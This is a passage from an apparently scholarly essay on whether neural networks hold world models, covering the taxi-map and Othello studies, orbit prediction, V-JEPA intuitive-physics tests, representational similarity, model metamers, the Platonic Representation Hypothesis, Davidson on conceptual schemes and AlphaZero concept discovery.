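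To find out what city the outputs describe, the team kept the intersections in their true places and had a program draw the streets that each generated route required. The program added an imaginary street only when no real one fit the route. For the network trained on random walks, it drew streets that ran east although the routes labelled them northwest, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Occasional errors by a network with a good map wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

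However, the drawing summarises the network's mistakes and is not a picture found inside it. The same network still completed 74% of its trips when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns, which would be surprising if it were using those imaginary streets to navigate.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games did well on both tests. The network trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same board differently, and it broke down immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves. This complicates the evidence from edits, in which many squares influenced that network's choice of move. A network may use its encoding of the board in familiar positions and still lack an encoding that works in all of them. (It may also have some reason to treat the openings differently,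 since an opening can reveal how strong the players are.)

Language models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle with three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 21%.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a useful next case because two good theories describe it in different terms, Kepler's through elliptical orbits and Newton's through gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

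The researchers then made 100 small sets of examples and trained a copy of the network on each set. Each set taught a new quantity that depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A few examples are consistent with many rules, so how a learner generalizes from them shows what it treats as similar. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

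They also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance doesn't appear at all. When the team replaced the network with a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases by their true states, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

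The formulas describe one trained network's predictions about five samples. A search like this will produce strange formulas when the predictions follow no simple rule, so we shouldn't conclude that the network contains five theories of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. The models received 450 positions and ten values of the force for each of five solar systems, and mostly predicted the remaining values badly. But the prompt didn't label the values as forces, so the models also had to infer what they were predicting.

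*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the transformer's failure to how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Before training, neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. In the trained network, the best linear probe accounted for only 86% of the variation in true position, and a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds of points. Newton's force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such an imprecise representation of position.

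Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, because the next position follows approximately from the last two and the acceleration a, with Δt the time between observations:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

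In networks limited to two positions, linear probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force but only about 90% of the variation in the quantities that define the ellipse. In networks with 100 positions, they accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse quantities and about 90% of the variation in force. The networks with 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

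The long-record network precisely encoded Kepler's ellipses, but anyone who had tested it only for forces would have concluded that it roughly grasped Newton's physics. Liu and colleagues regard this network as a mere curve-fitter and speculate that the force-based one would cope better with truly unfamiliar situations. Their linear probes show what information the networks encode, but not whether the networks use it.

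### Surprise as a test of physics

Developmental psychologists can't ask infants what they expect, so they show them a possible and an impossible event and record which one they look at longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this violation-of-expectation method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA is the predecessor of V-JEPA 2 and, like it, learns by predicting embeddings rather than pixels.

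They feed V-JEPA the start of a clip, and its predictor P estimates the embeddings of the coming frames. The encoder E then computes embeddings from the frames that actually follow. The distance between the two is the surprise:

$$S = \lVert P(E(\text{past})) - E(\text{future}) \rVert_1$$

The clips come in pairs that differ in one event. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen, then comes out again in one clip and vanishes in the other. V-JEPA passes if the impossible clip gets the higher surprise score, so chance accuracy is 50%.

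The largest version passed 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. To compare physical principles, Garrido and colleagues tested five trained copies of a smaller version against 20 untrained networks.

| Principle | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden objects still exist | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
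| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Training did not significantly improve V-JEPA's scores on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The researchers chose the length of past video that gave the best score for each model and principle, so these scores are close to the best V-JEPA can do.

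Garrido and colleagues ran the same test on VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts missing pixels, and it did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two language models that accept video, when asked to pick the impossible clip. The researchers conclude that predicting in a learned space of embeddings is enough to acquire intuitive physics. The comparison favours V-JEPA's approach, but VideoMAEv2 also had different training data, which could explain part of the difference.

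Performance fell sharply on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a successor benchmark with more complex scenes and moving cameras, where most models scored at chance and people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA 2's newer training recipe didn't clearly help on the three older benchmarks. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), a V-JEPA 2 network averaged 71.2% across them, against 74.1% for a V-JEPA network of the same size.

### What else can raise the score

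*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind these scores, which is that if a model's predictions capture real physics, plausible videos should produce less surprise than implausible ones. But a model that shows this pattern doesn't necessarily capture real physics. An object that teleports breaks the laws of physics, but it also moves in a way that hardly ever occurs in ordinary video, so a network could react to the odd motion alone.

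To separate the two, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, took physically possible videos and flipped them left to right, flipped them upside down, or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion. The left-right flip also leaves the physics intact, but the upside-down flip makes things fall upwards, and reversing time can make motion implausible. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the mirrored ones, as it should if V-JEPA has learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, its surprise rose only for the mirrored videos, even though their physics was intact.

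Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found an even clearer failure in V-JEPA 2. They simulated a sphere above either a solid platform or a gap, and made it either stop at the height of the platform or fall past it. Stopping is possible only when the platform is there, and falling past is possible only when there is a gap. The average surprise score was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform. The score therefore depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether the motion was possible. The cut-off they chose for calling a clip impossible wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform.

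They also froze Physion++ videos of colliding and falling objects on a single frame, and the surprise score usually rose, even though a scene in which nothing happens breaks no physical laws. This preprint comes from two secondary schools and needs replication, which the published code should make easier. V-JEPA 2 may still encode a little physical information that the surprise score measures badly. On IntPhys 2, a linear probe on its activations separated possible from impossible clips 57.9% of the time, while the same probe on VideoMAE2, a pixel-predicting network, was at chance.

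An impossible clip can also get the higher surprise score because of something elsewhere in the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and measured surprise only there. For a small V-JEPA network trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the local and overall scores ranked the two clips differently in 28.7% of 150 pairs. Much of this disagreement may be noise, since the network was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure. But a similar network, trained on other recordings from children's cameras, fell from about 80% to 54% accuracy on continuity when Xu and Cai counted only the relevant patches, so some of its correct answers had little to do with the violation.

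These tests also involve only watching. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a plausible prediction doesn't establish that a model captures the effects of actions or would help an agent decide. Hristov and colleagues therefore tested three models that predict the results of actions. Prediction error rose in all three when the researchers supplied the wrong action, which is some evidence that the models track consequences, but it also rose when they changed only the colours.

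### Testing one ability at a time

If a model can answer questions, researchers can test the parts of its world model separately. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, call this an atomic evaluation. They built more than 100,000 questions in six simulators, covering 23 abilities, and gave them to 15 models that take images and text. Some questions test perception, such as which object is larger, and others test prediction, such as what a scene will look like after a push. The wrong answer choices show what would have happened after a different action or from a different starting point, so a model can't find the right one just by picking a realistic picture.

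Almost all the models were near chance at distinguishing the paths of moving objects. Qwen2-VL, which had the best average, correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator and 59.2% in another. Even in the first simulator, it was close to chance at predicting the result of pushing an object. Misperceiving the scene doesn't explain the failed predictions. When Gao and colleagues kept only the questions for which a model had perceived the starting scene correctly, accuracy on the physics tasks changed by about four points at most.

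The researchers also changed one property at a time to see whether the models' judgments about another property changed too. The models tended to judge that blue objects were moving faster than green ones. Speed doesn't depend on colour in any of the simulators, so this is a small incoherence of the same kind as the impossible streets.

Newer models did better, though Gao and colleagues tested them on only 100 questions per task. Accuracy at predicting movement through a simulated city rose from 60% for GPT-4o to between 81% and 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, compared with 98% for people. Accuracy at working out positions from several views stayed at or below 70%, while people scored above 90%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

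### What a failure shows

A system that fails such tests may understand the subject only partly or not at all, or it may have a consistent understanding of the world but divide it up differently than we do. We can tell these cases apart to some extent because each should produce a different pattern of failure.

Learning to predict moves helped the Othello transformer in the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues with a new question about the same game. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that had the same further training but had never learned to predict moves. If a system understands nothing, its earlier training shouldn't help it in this way.

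Partial understanding should produce failures with recognisable limits. V-JEPA's results look like this, since it succeeds on hidden objects but fails on collisions. However, the doubts about surprise scores make the pattern less trustworthy. We would also expect patchy success under Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis.

To show that a system divides up the world differently, researchers have to name the categories it uses instead and repeat the tests with them. Vafa and colleagues did this for Othello. Many different boards allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. In all five types of network they tested, predictions on new tasks differed less between boards with the same legal moves than between boards with different legal moves. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced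 were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

The danger is that with enough freedom to choose the categories, we can make any set of outputs consistent. For example, we could say that the taxi network has a flawless map of an imaginary city, whose extra flyovers account for the network's mistakes. This is Fodor's disjunction problem on a larger scale. An alternative description should therefore be much shorter than a list of the outputs it covers, and should correctly predict what the system does in cases nobody had tried when the description was proposed. Kepler's ellipses are easily short enough, but a map that needs another imaginary street whenever the network makes another mistake is not.

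Behavioural tests don't require reading a system's internal states, but they still rely on human categories. The tester has to decide in advance which histories lead to the same state, such as the same street corner, board position or arrangement of planets. A system that represents the world in ways unfamiliar to people might fail every version of the test they thought to try.

This is less of a problem for GQN, because its developers know which room each set of images shows. If two sets of views each show the whole of the same room, GQN should predict the same images from any new position, even if the two vectors it produces are quite different. Scene algebra fails across different sets of viewpoints, but this shows only that the vectors differ. If the predicted images also differed, GQN would be representing the same room as two different rooms.

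## Comparing machine and human representations

Researchers can also study a system without choosing its categories in advance. They test which things it treats as similar and compare the results with people's judgements, which doesn't require knowing what any activation stands for.

### How to measure similarity

The standard method is representational similarity analysis. Suppose we have pictures of a lizard, a dog and a fern, and people rate how alike each pair is from 0 to 10. We then show the pictures to a network and compare the activation vectors it computes for them. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

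$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In an invented example, network A encodes the lizard as (3, 4), the dog as (5, 0) and the fern as (4, 3). Network B encodes them as (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5).

| Pair | People's rating | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 7 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
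| Lizard and fern | 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Dog and fern | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Ratings and cosines are on different scales, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compare only their order. With d for the difference between a pair's two ranks and n for the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

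Network B ranks the pairs in the same order as people do, so its correlation with them is 1. Network A puts the lizard closest to the fern, perhaps because both are green. Its ranks differ from people's by 2, 1 and 1, so its correlation with them is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

Rotating all of a network's vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the arbitrary rotation in GQN's code wouldn't matter here. But the score doesn't depend on what the items are, so three towns at suitable distances from one another would perfectly match people's ratings of the lizard, dog and fern. Chance can also produce a match. If we randomly reassign network B's vectors to the three pictures, one arrangement in six still gives a correlation of 1, though real studies use far more items.

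### Similar judgements for different reasons

A single correlation doesn't explain why two systems agree or disagree. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties behind similarity judgements. They used 4.7 million existing answers from people who saw pictures of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

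Mahner and colleagues gave the same odd-one-out task to VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, using 24,102 pictures of the same objects. In each of 20 million triplets, they counted the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations as the network's choice. They then looked for a short list of numbers to describe each object that would predict the choices, working separately for people and the network. The lists needed 68 numbers, or dimensions, for people and 70 for the network.

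The two overall patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55. Two experts then judged what each dimension was about, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is food. The network had more dimensions that were about appearance, such as roundness, or that mixed meaning and appearance. Four other networks showed the same bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions as well as pictures.

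Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in detail. On an animal dimension, some animals scored high in the human representation but very low in the network's, where cages and mesh scored high. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions, so their agreement on a triplet is weak evidence that they represent the objects alike.

People made these judgements by comparing pictures at their own pace. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on appearance when they only need to recognise an object. If so, the network may resemble human vision more than human thought about objects.

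### Noise that a network takes for a photograph

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light. Researchers call stimuli metamers when they differ physically but a given system treats them as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for artificial neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

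Feather and colleagues showed a network a natural image and recorded its activations at one stage. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels in small steps, with the weights fixed, until the noise produced nearly the same activations. In these networks each stage depends only on the one before, so all later stages matched too. They kept the resulting image only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images match each other, and if the network assigned it to the original's category.

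People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The experiments tested ten networks trained to recognise objects, with 22 people for the first five networks and 21 for the rest. People could recognise metamers from early stages, which looked much like the originals. Their accuracy was near chance for metamers from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from two speech-recognition networks also became much harder for people to identify at late stages. The samples were small, but the effects were very large.

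Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, so the labels were not the cause. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to fool the network, like the noise that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. This training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images.

Other networks generally couldn't recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network either. The metamers that people recognised best also tended to be recognisable to other networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between people and networks comes from peculiarities of individual networks rather than from a way of seeing that machines share.

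Perhaps each person has such peculiarities too. Nobody can test this directly, because making a metamer this way would require reading and matching the activations inside a brain. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to training and design greatly reduced the effect in networks, so a system can recognise things without it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that human brains lack the effect.

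Metamers are a concrete example of Fodor's disjunction problem, since a network's state might mean "dog" or "dog or noise of this kind". According to theories that base a state's content on its use, the network makes a mistake when the noise triggers the state, because the noise played no part in making the state useful.

### Whether networks are converging

There is also evidence that networks are becoming more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality that produces them.

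Huh and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same items by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item, they listed the k items that each network treats as most similar, and calculated what share of the two lists overlaps. The score is the average share over all items. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another on this measure. The researchers also compared language networks with vision networks, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched a vision network's neighbours for the pictures.

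They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world, in which some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together. For two observations a and b, the product of their vectors then becomes

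$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where P(a,b) is the probability of observing both close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. If a and b each have probability 10% and occur together with probability 5%, that is five times what chance would give, and the logarithm is about 1.6. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one sentence, these ratios would be the same for pictures as for sentences, and both kinds of network would learn the same similarities.

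Real images and text don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions brought language and vision networks closer together, as the theory suggests. But the highest alignment score between them was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

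*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways in which larger networks can appear more alike than they are. First, many measures that compare everything in one representation with everything in the other give scores above zero even for unrelated networks. This false similarity grows as the vectors get longer relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky match rises from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

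The correction extends the shuffling in the lizard example. It repeatedly shuffles how items in one network are paired with items in the other, and calculates the score each time. When a study reports the best score from many layer pairs, the correction also takes the best score across those pairs for each shuffle. A real score counts as similarity only if it is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

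After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall structure. Agreement about nearest neighbours survived, even between vision and language, but agreement about how far away those neighbours are did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on which things are close to which. Chance affects the neighbour measure much less, because for n items its expected score in unrelated networks is

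$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

whatever the length of the vectors. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1%. A score of 0.16 would then be far above chance, even though most neighbours would still differ.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between a network's performance and its similarity to others appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. It adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks' representations are aligned but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability of events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that they mean a representation of those probabilities, and that their formula gives one candidate.

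Kim thinks the world is the only thing that independently trained networks have in common, so their convergence is indirect evidence that they capture its structure. But the networks are also shaped by people, who choose what to photograph and what to write about, and Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often want AI to resemble human thinking. Photographers' habits can't explain the work Kim cites by Edamadaka and colleagues, in which networks for small molecules, materials and proteins became more alike as they improved, despite often having separate training data.

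Landau and Keren argue that even real convergence wouldn't show what the networks represent. Similarity scores can show that two networks organise their inputs in the same way, but the networks might only have developed similar useful structures. If we found the delivery robot's door unit in every other robot, we still wouldn't know whether it meant "closed" or "blocked".

Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that are good at many tasks. In 2024 they saw less of it outside vision and language, and they noted that robotics had no standard way of representing the state of the world. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect a specialised system like GQN's arm to encode a room as other machines do, let alone as people do.

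### Bringing vision networks closer to people

Networks could become more like one another without becoming more like people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a vision network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and training goal mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well but did worse on royal and sports-related objects.

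In a 2025 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to reduce the difference between machine and human representations directly. They suspected that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but miss broad ones. Dogs and fish look very different, yet people group them together as animals. One network, for example, placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background.

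Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers first made a teacher model to imitate them. They adjusted the representations of an existing network, SigLIP, to fit the human odd-one-out answers that Mahner and colleagues had also used. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the maximum of 66.7% possible given how much people disagree with each other. The researchers then used the teacher model to pick the odd one out in ten million triplets of new photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce its answers.

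To test the results, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. Some triplets had pictures from three broad categories, some had pictures from only one, and some had two pictures from one category and a third from another. Random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
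| One category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

In two rows, the adjusted networks score higher than the level of agreement among people because the test compares them with the majority answer, which individuals don't always give. The networks also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer to judge, especially those from broad categories.

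The adjusted networks also did better on other tasks. When they had to classify pictures after seeing one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy on photographs chosen to mislead networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So some of the difference between these networks and people was a weakness, not just another good way to categorize things.

### Real properties or artefacts

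Some differences between machine and human representations may arise because networks use patterns in images that people can't see. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that some of these patterns do predict what the images show. One way to test this is to train a new network on pictures in which only the invisible pattern matches the label, then test it on ordinary photographs. If it does well, the pattern must carry information about ordinary photographs too.

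The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether features that only machines can detect are artefacts or real properties of things. An artefact is something the process of observing produces, like lens flare in a photograph.

One reason to consider machine-only features real is that human eyesight is a poor test of what exists. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't, and those markings are real. If a pattern also reliably goes with a category in photographs that no network has processed before, the connection can't be a product of the network alone. Agreement between networks is further evidence. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and goals, and found some that recur across them. The shared dimensions include properties that people recognise, so this doesn't show that machine-only features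 are widely shared. But a machine-only feature that did recur would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of one network.

The metamers are the best evidence for artefacts. If a network's response to noise depended on a real property of dogs, we might expect other good networks to respond to the same noise, but they mostly don't. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* mentions findings that networks can develop distinct intermediate representations just because their training began from different random numbers. A representation that changes with the random starting point is unlikely to reflect a real property of dogs. Agreement between networks doesn't rule out an artefact either, because networks trained on the same photographs can all learn the same accidental pattern in them. The cages and mesh in VGG-16's animal dimension might be an example, if many of the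 animals in its training photographs were caged.

However, an artefact can also carry information about a real property. Suppose that closing a door in the delivery robot's building makes the corridor lights flicker slightly, and the robot's camera records this as stripes too faint for people to see. The stripes are an artefact of the camera, but they carry information about the door, so a unit that detects them could guide the robot well until it moves to a building with different lights. According to theories on which a representation's content depends on how it is used, the unit could represent the closed door and detect the stripes only as a means of doing so. Similarly, a driver's belief that the tank is empty is about the petrol, even though the driver sees only a gauge.

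We therefore have to answer Buckner's question one feature at a time. A feature that predicts the same thing with new cameras, places and training collections can reasonably be considered a real property of what the camera sees. A feature that works only within a single collection may still be informative, but mostly about how people made the collection. A feature that predicts nothing and that only one network responds to is an artefact of that network.

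### Resemblance, meaning and understanding

A low similarity score doesn't show that a system's states mean nothing to it. A dog can tell people apart by smell in ways no person can follow. Similarly, GQN's vector could be about a ball for the arm that uses it, even if the vector groups scenes in a way no person would. Fenoglio would disagree, but his objection would apply equally to a vector that matched human judgements perfectly.

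A high similarity score doesn't establish understanding either. A file of people's average ratings would match those ratings perfectly without understanding anything. Feather and colleagues admit that their metamer test has a similar weakness, since a system that passed every image through unchanged would succeed without recognising anything. The networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted came to resemble people because training rewarded them for copying a teacher model that imitated people.

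The networks' improvement on other tasks is better evidence of understanding than their resemblance to people. A network that can recognise a new kind of animal from one example has organised its information in a useful way, which philosophers often treat as a sign of understanding. Copying people happened to produce that organisation here, but a network that learned new animals just as quickly by arranging them in a way nobody had thought of would provide equally good evidence of understanding.

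## Teaching people a machine's concepts

If a network arranged animals in a way nobody had thought of, people might be able to learn its arrangement. We learn unfamiliar categories from one another all the time, often from a few examples and without a definition. Researchers have tried to teach people concepts from a chess program. But people have long argued about whether we could ever have reason to think anyone has concepts we can't translate into our own.

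### Concepts that nobody could translate

In philosophy, a conceptual scheme is the whole system of categories someone uses to make sense of experience. Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of a scheme completely different from ours. He treats having a scheme as having a language, so a completely different scheme would be a language we couldn't translate at all. We would then need some reason other than translation to think it was a language.

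One possible reason is that the alien language organises the world. Davidson replies that we can only organise something that contains several things. We can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but we wouldn't know what to do if someone told us to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. If the alien language sorts the same things as ours, we already share a great deal with its speakers and can describe where their categories differ.

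Another possible reason is that the language fits experience, in that its theories agree with the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Here Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence s, a statement of the form

$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

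where p is a translation of s into the language we are using. "Schnee ist weiss", for example, is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation, and so could never apply the description "true but untranslatable" to anything.

Partial failures of translation are easier to understand. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a "yawl". Either your friend has misidentified the boat or uses the word differently from you, and you can only decide which by assuming that you agree about most other things. Davidson thinks all interpretation depends on this assumption, and concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours. He adds that we can't conclude that everyone shares one scheme either. In reply, *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that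 his step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" rests on an equivocation.

The argument applies awkwardly to machines. GQN's vector contains no sentences, and Davidson would probably deny that a system without a language has concepts. That leaves open whether the vector is about a ball. The step about truth is also less convincing when we can measure success without translating anything. If a chess program beats everyone, it has got something right about chess, even if nobody can explain what that is.

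His point about partial failure still holds up, because researchers can recognise an unfamiliar concept only against a background they share with the machine. In chess, that shared background is large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal states of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play without seeing any human games.

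### Not yet legible and never legible

The philosopher Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). According to Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Nagel was arguing against the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. This is weaker than the claim that we can conceive of everything now. For example, someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about snow falling, but could learn to after seeing it once.

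Nagel points out that people whose mental age remains nine can never grasp some truths that other adults can. Beings as far above us as we are above them might grasp truths we never could. It would be strange if reality stopped exactly where our own abilities do. Edward finds this argument incomplete because Nagel explains why the thesis that reality stops there is hard to believe, but doesn't examine the reasons philosophers such as Davidson have given for it.

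Edward gives a different example, of a child who knows the rules of chess and asks why a player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and show how on the board, but the child can't follow and never will. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate. So even if we could state every truth in our own concepts, as Davidson's view suggests, we might not be able to understand some of those statements.

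With GQN, we are in a position rather like the child's. Like the man in Searle's room, we could check all the arithmetic behind the arm's 64 numbers and still not see why they represent the ball as being on the left.

A state that people can't read now may therefore become readable once they learn a new concept, as with snow. It may instead involve only familiar concepts, but in a combination too long for anyone to follow, in which case better tools or summaries might help. Or it may depend on a concept that no human could acquire. Only this last kind is certain to stay unreadable, but people can't tell which kind a state is until someone reads it.

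### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then to teach them to some of the best players in the world. There was some reason to expect such concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but the figure fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. (As the discs that Othello-GPT encoded as "mine" and "theirs" showed, a low figure may only mean that researchers chose the wrong labels.)

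Like its successor MuZero, AlphaZero uses a neural network to search through possible continuations before it chooses a move. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned only late in training, Schut and colleagues looked for positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger player scores about 60% on average.

For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with a worse one from the same search. They assumed that AlphaZero encodes a concept as a direction in its activations, and that a plan based on the concept keeps the activations further along this direction than the rejected plan does. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at each move t of the chosen and rejected continuations, the task is to find a vector v that satisfies

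$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, makes most of them zero and so leaves out whatever is irrelevant. The method must also exclude an all-zero v, which would satisfy every inequality. Suppose there were only three activations, with values (3, 1, 4) and then (2, 1, 6) in the chosen continuation, and (3, 2, 1) and then (5, 1, 2) in the rejected one. With v = (0, 0, 1), the chosen continuation scores higher both times, 4 against 1 and then 6 against 2, so the third activation may encode the plan's goal. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected continuations that branched off at later moves, to reduce noise.

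### Filtering for teachability and novelty

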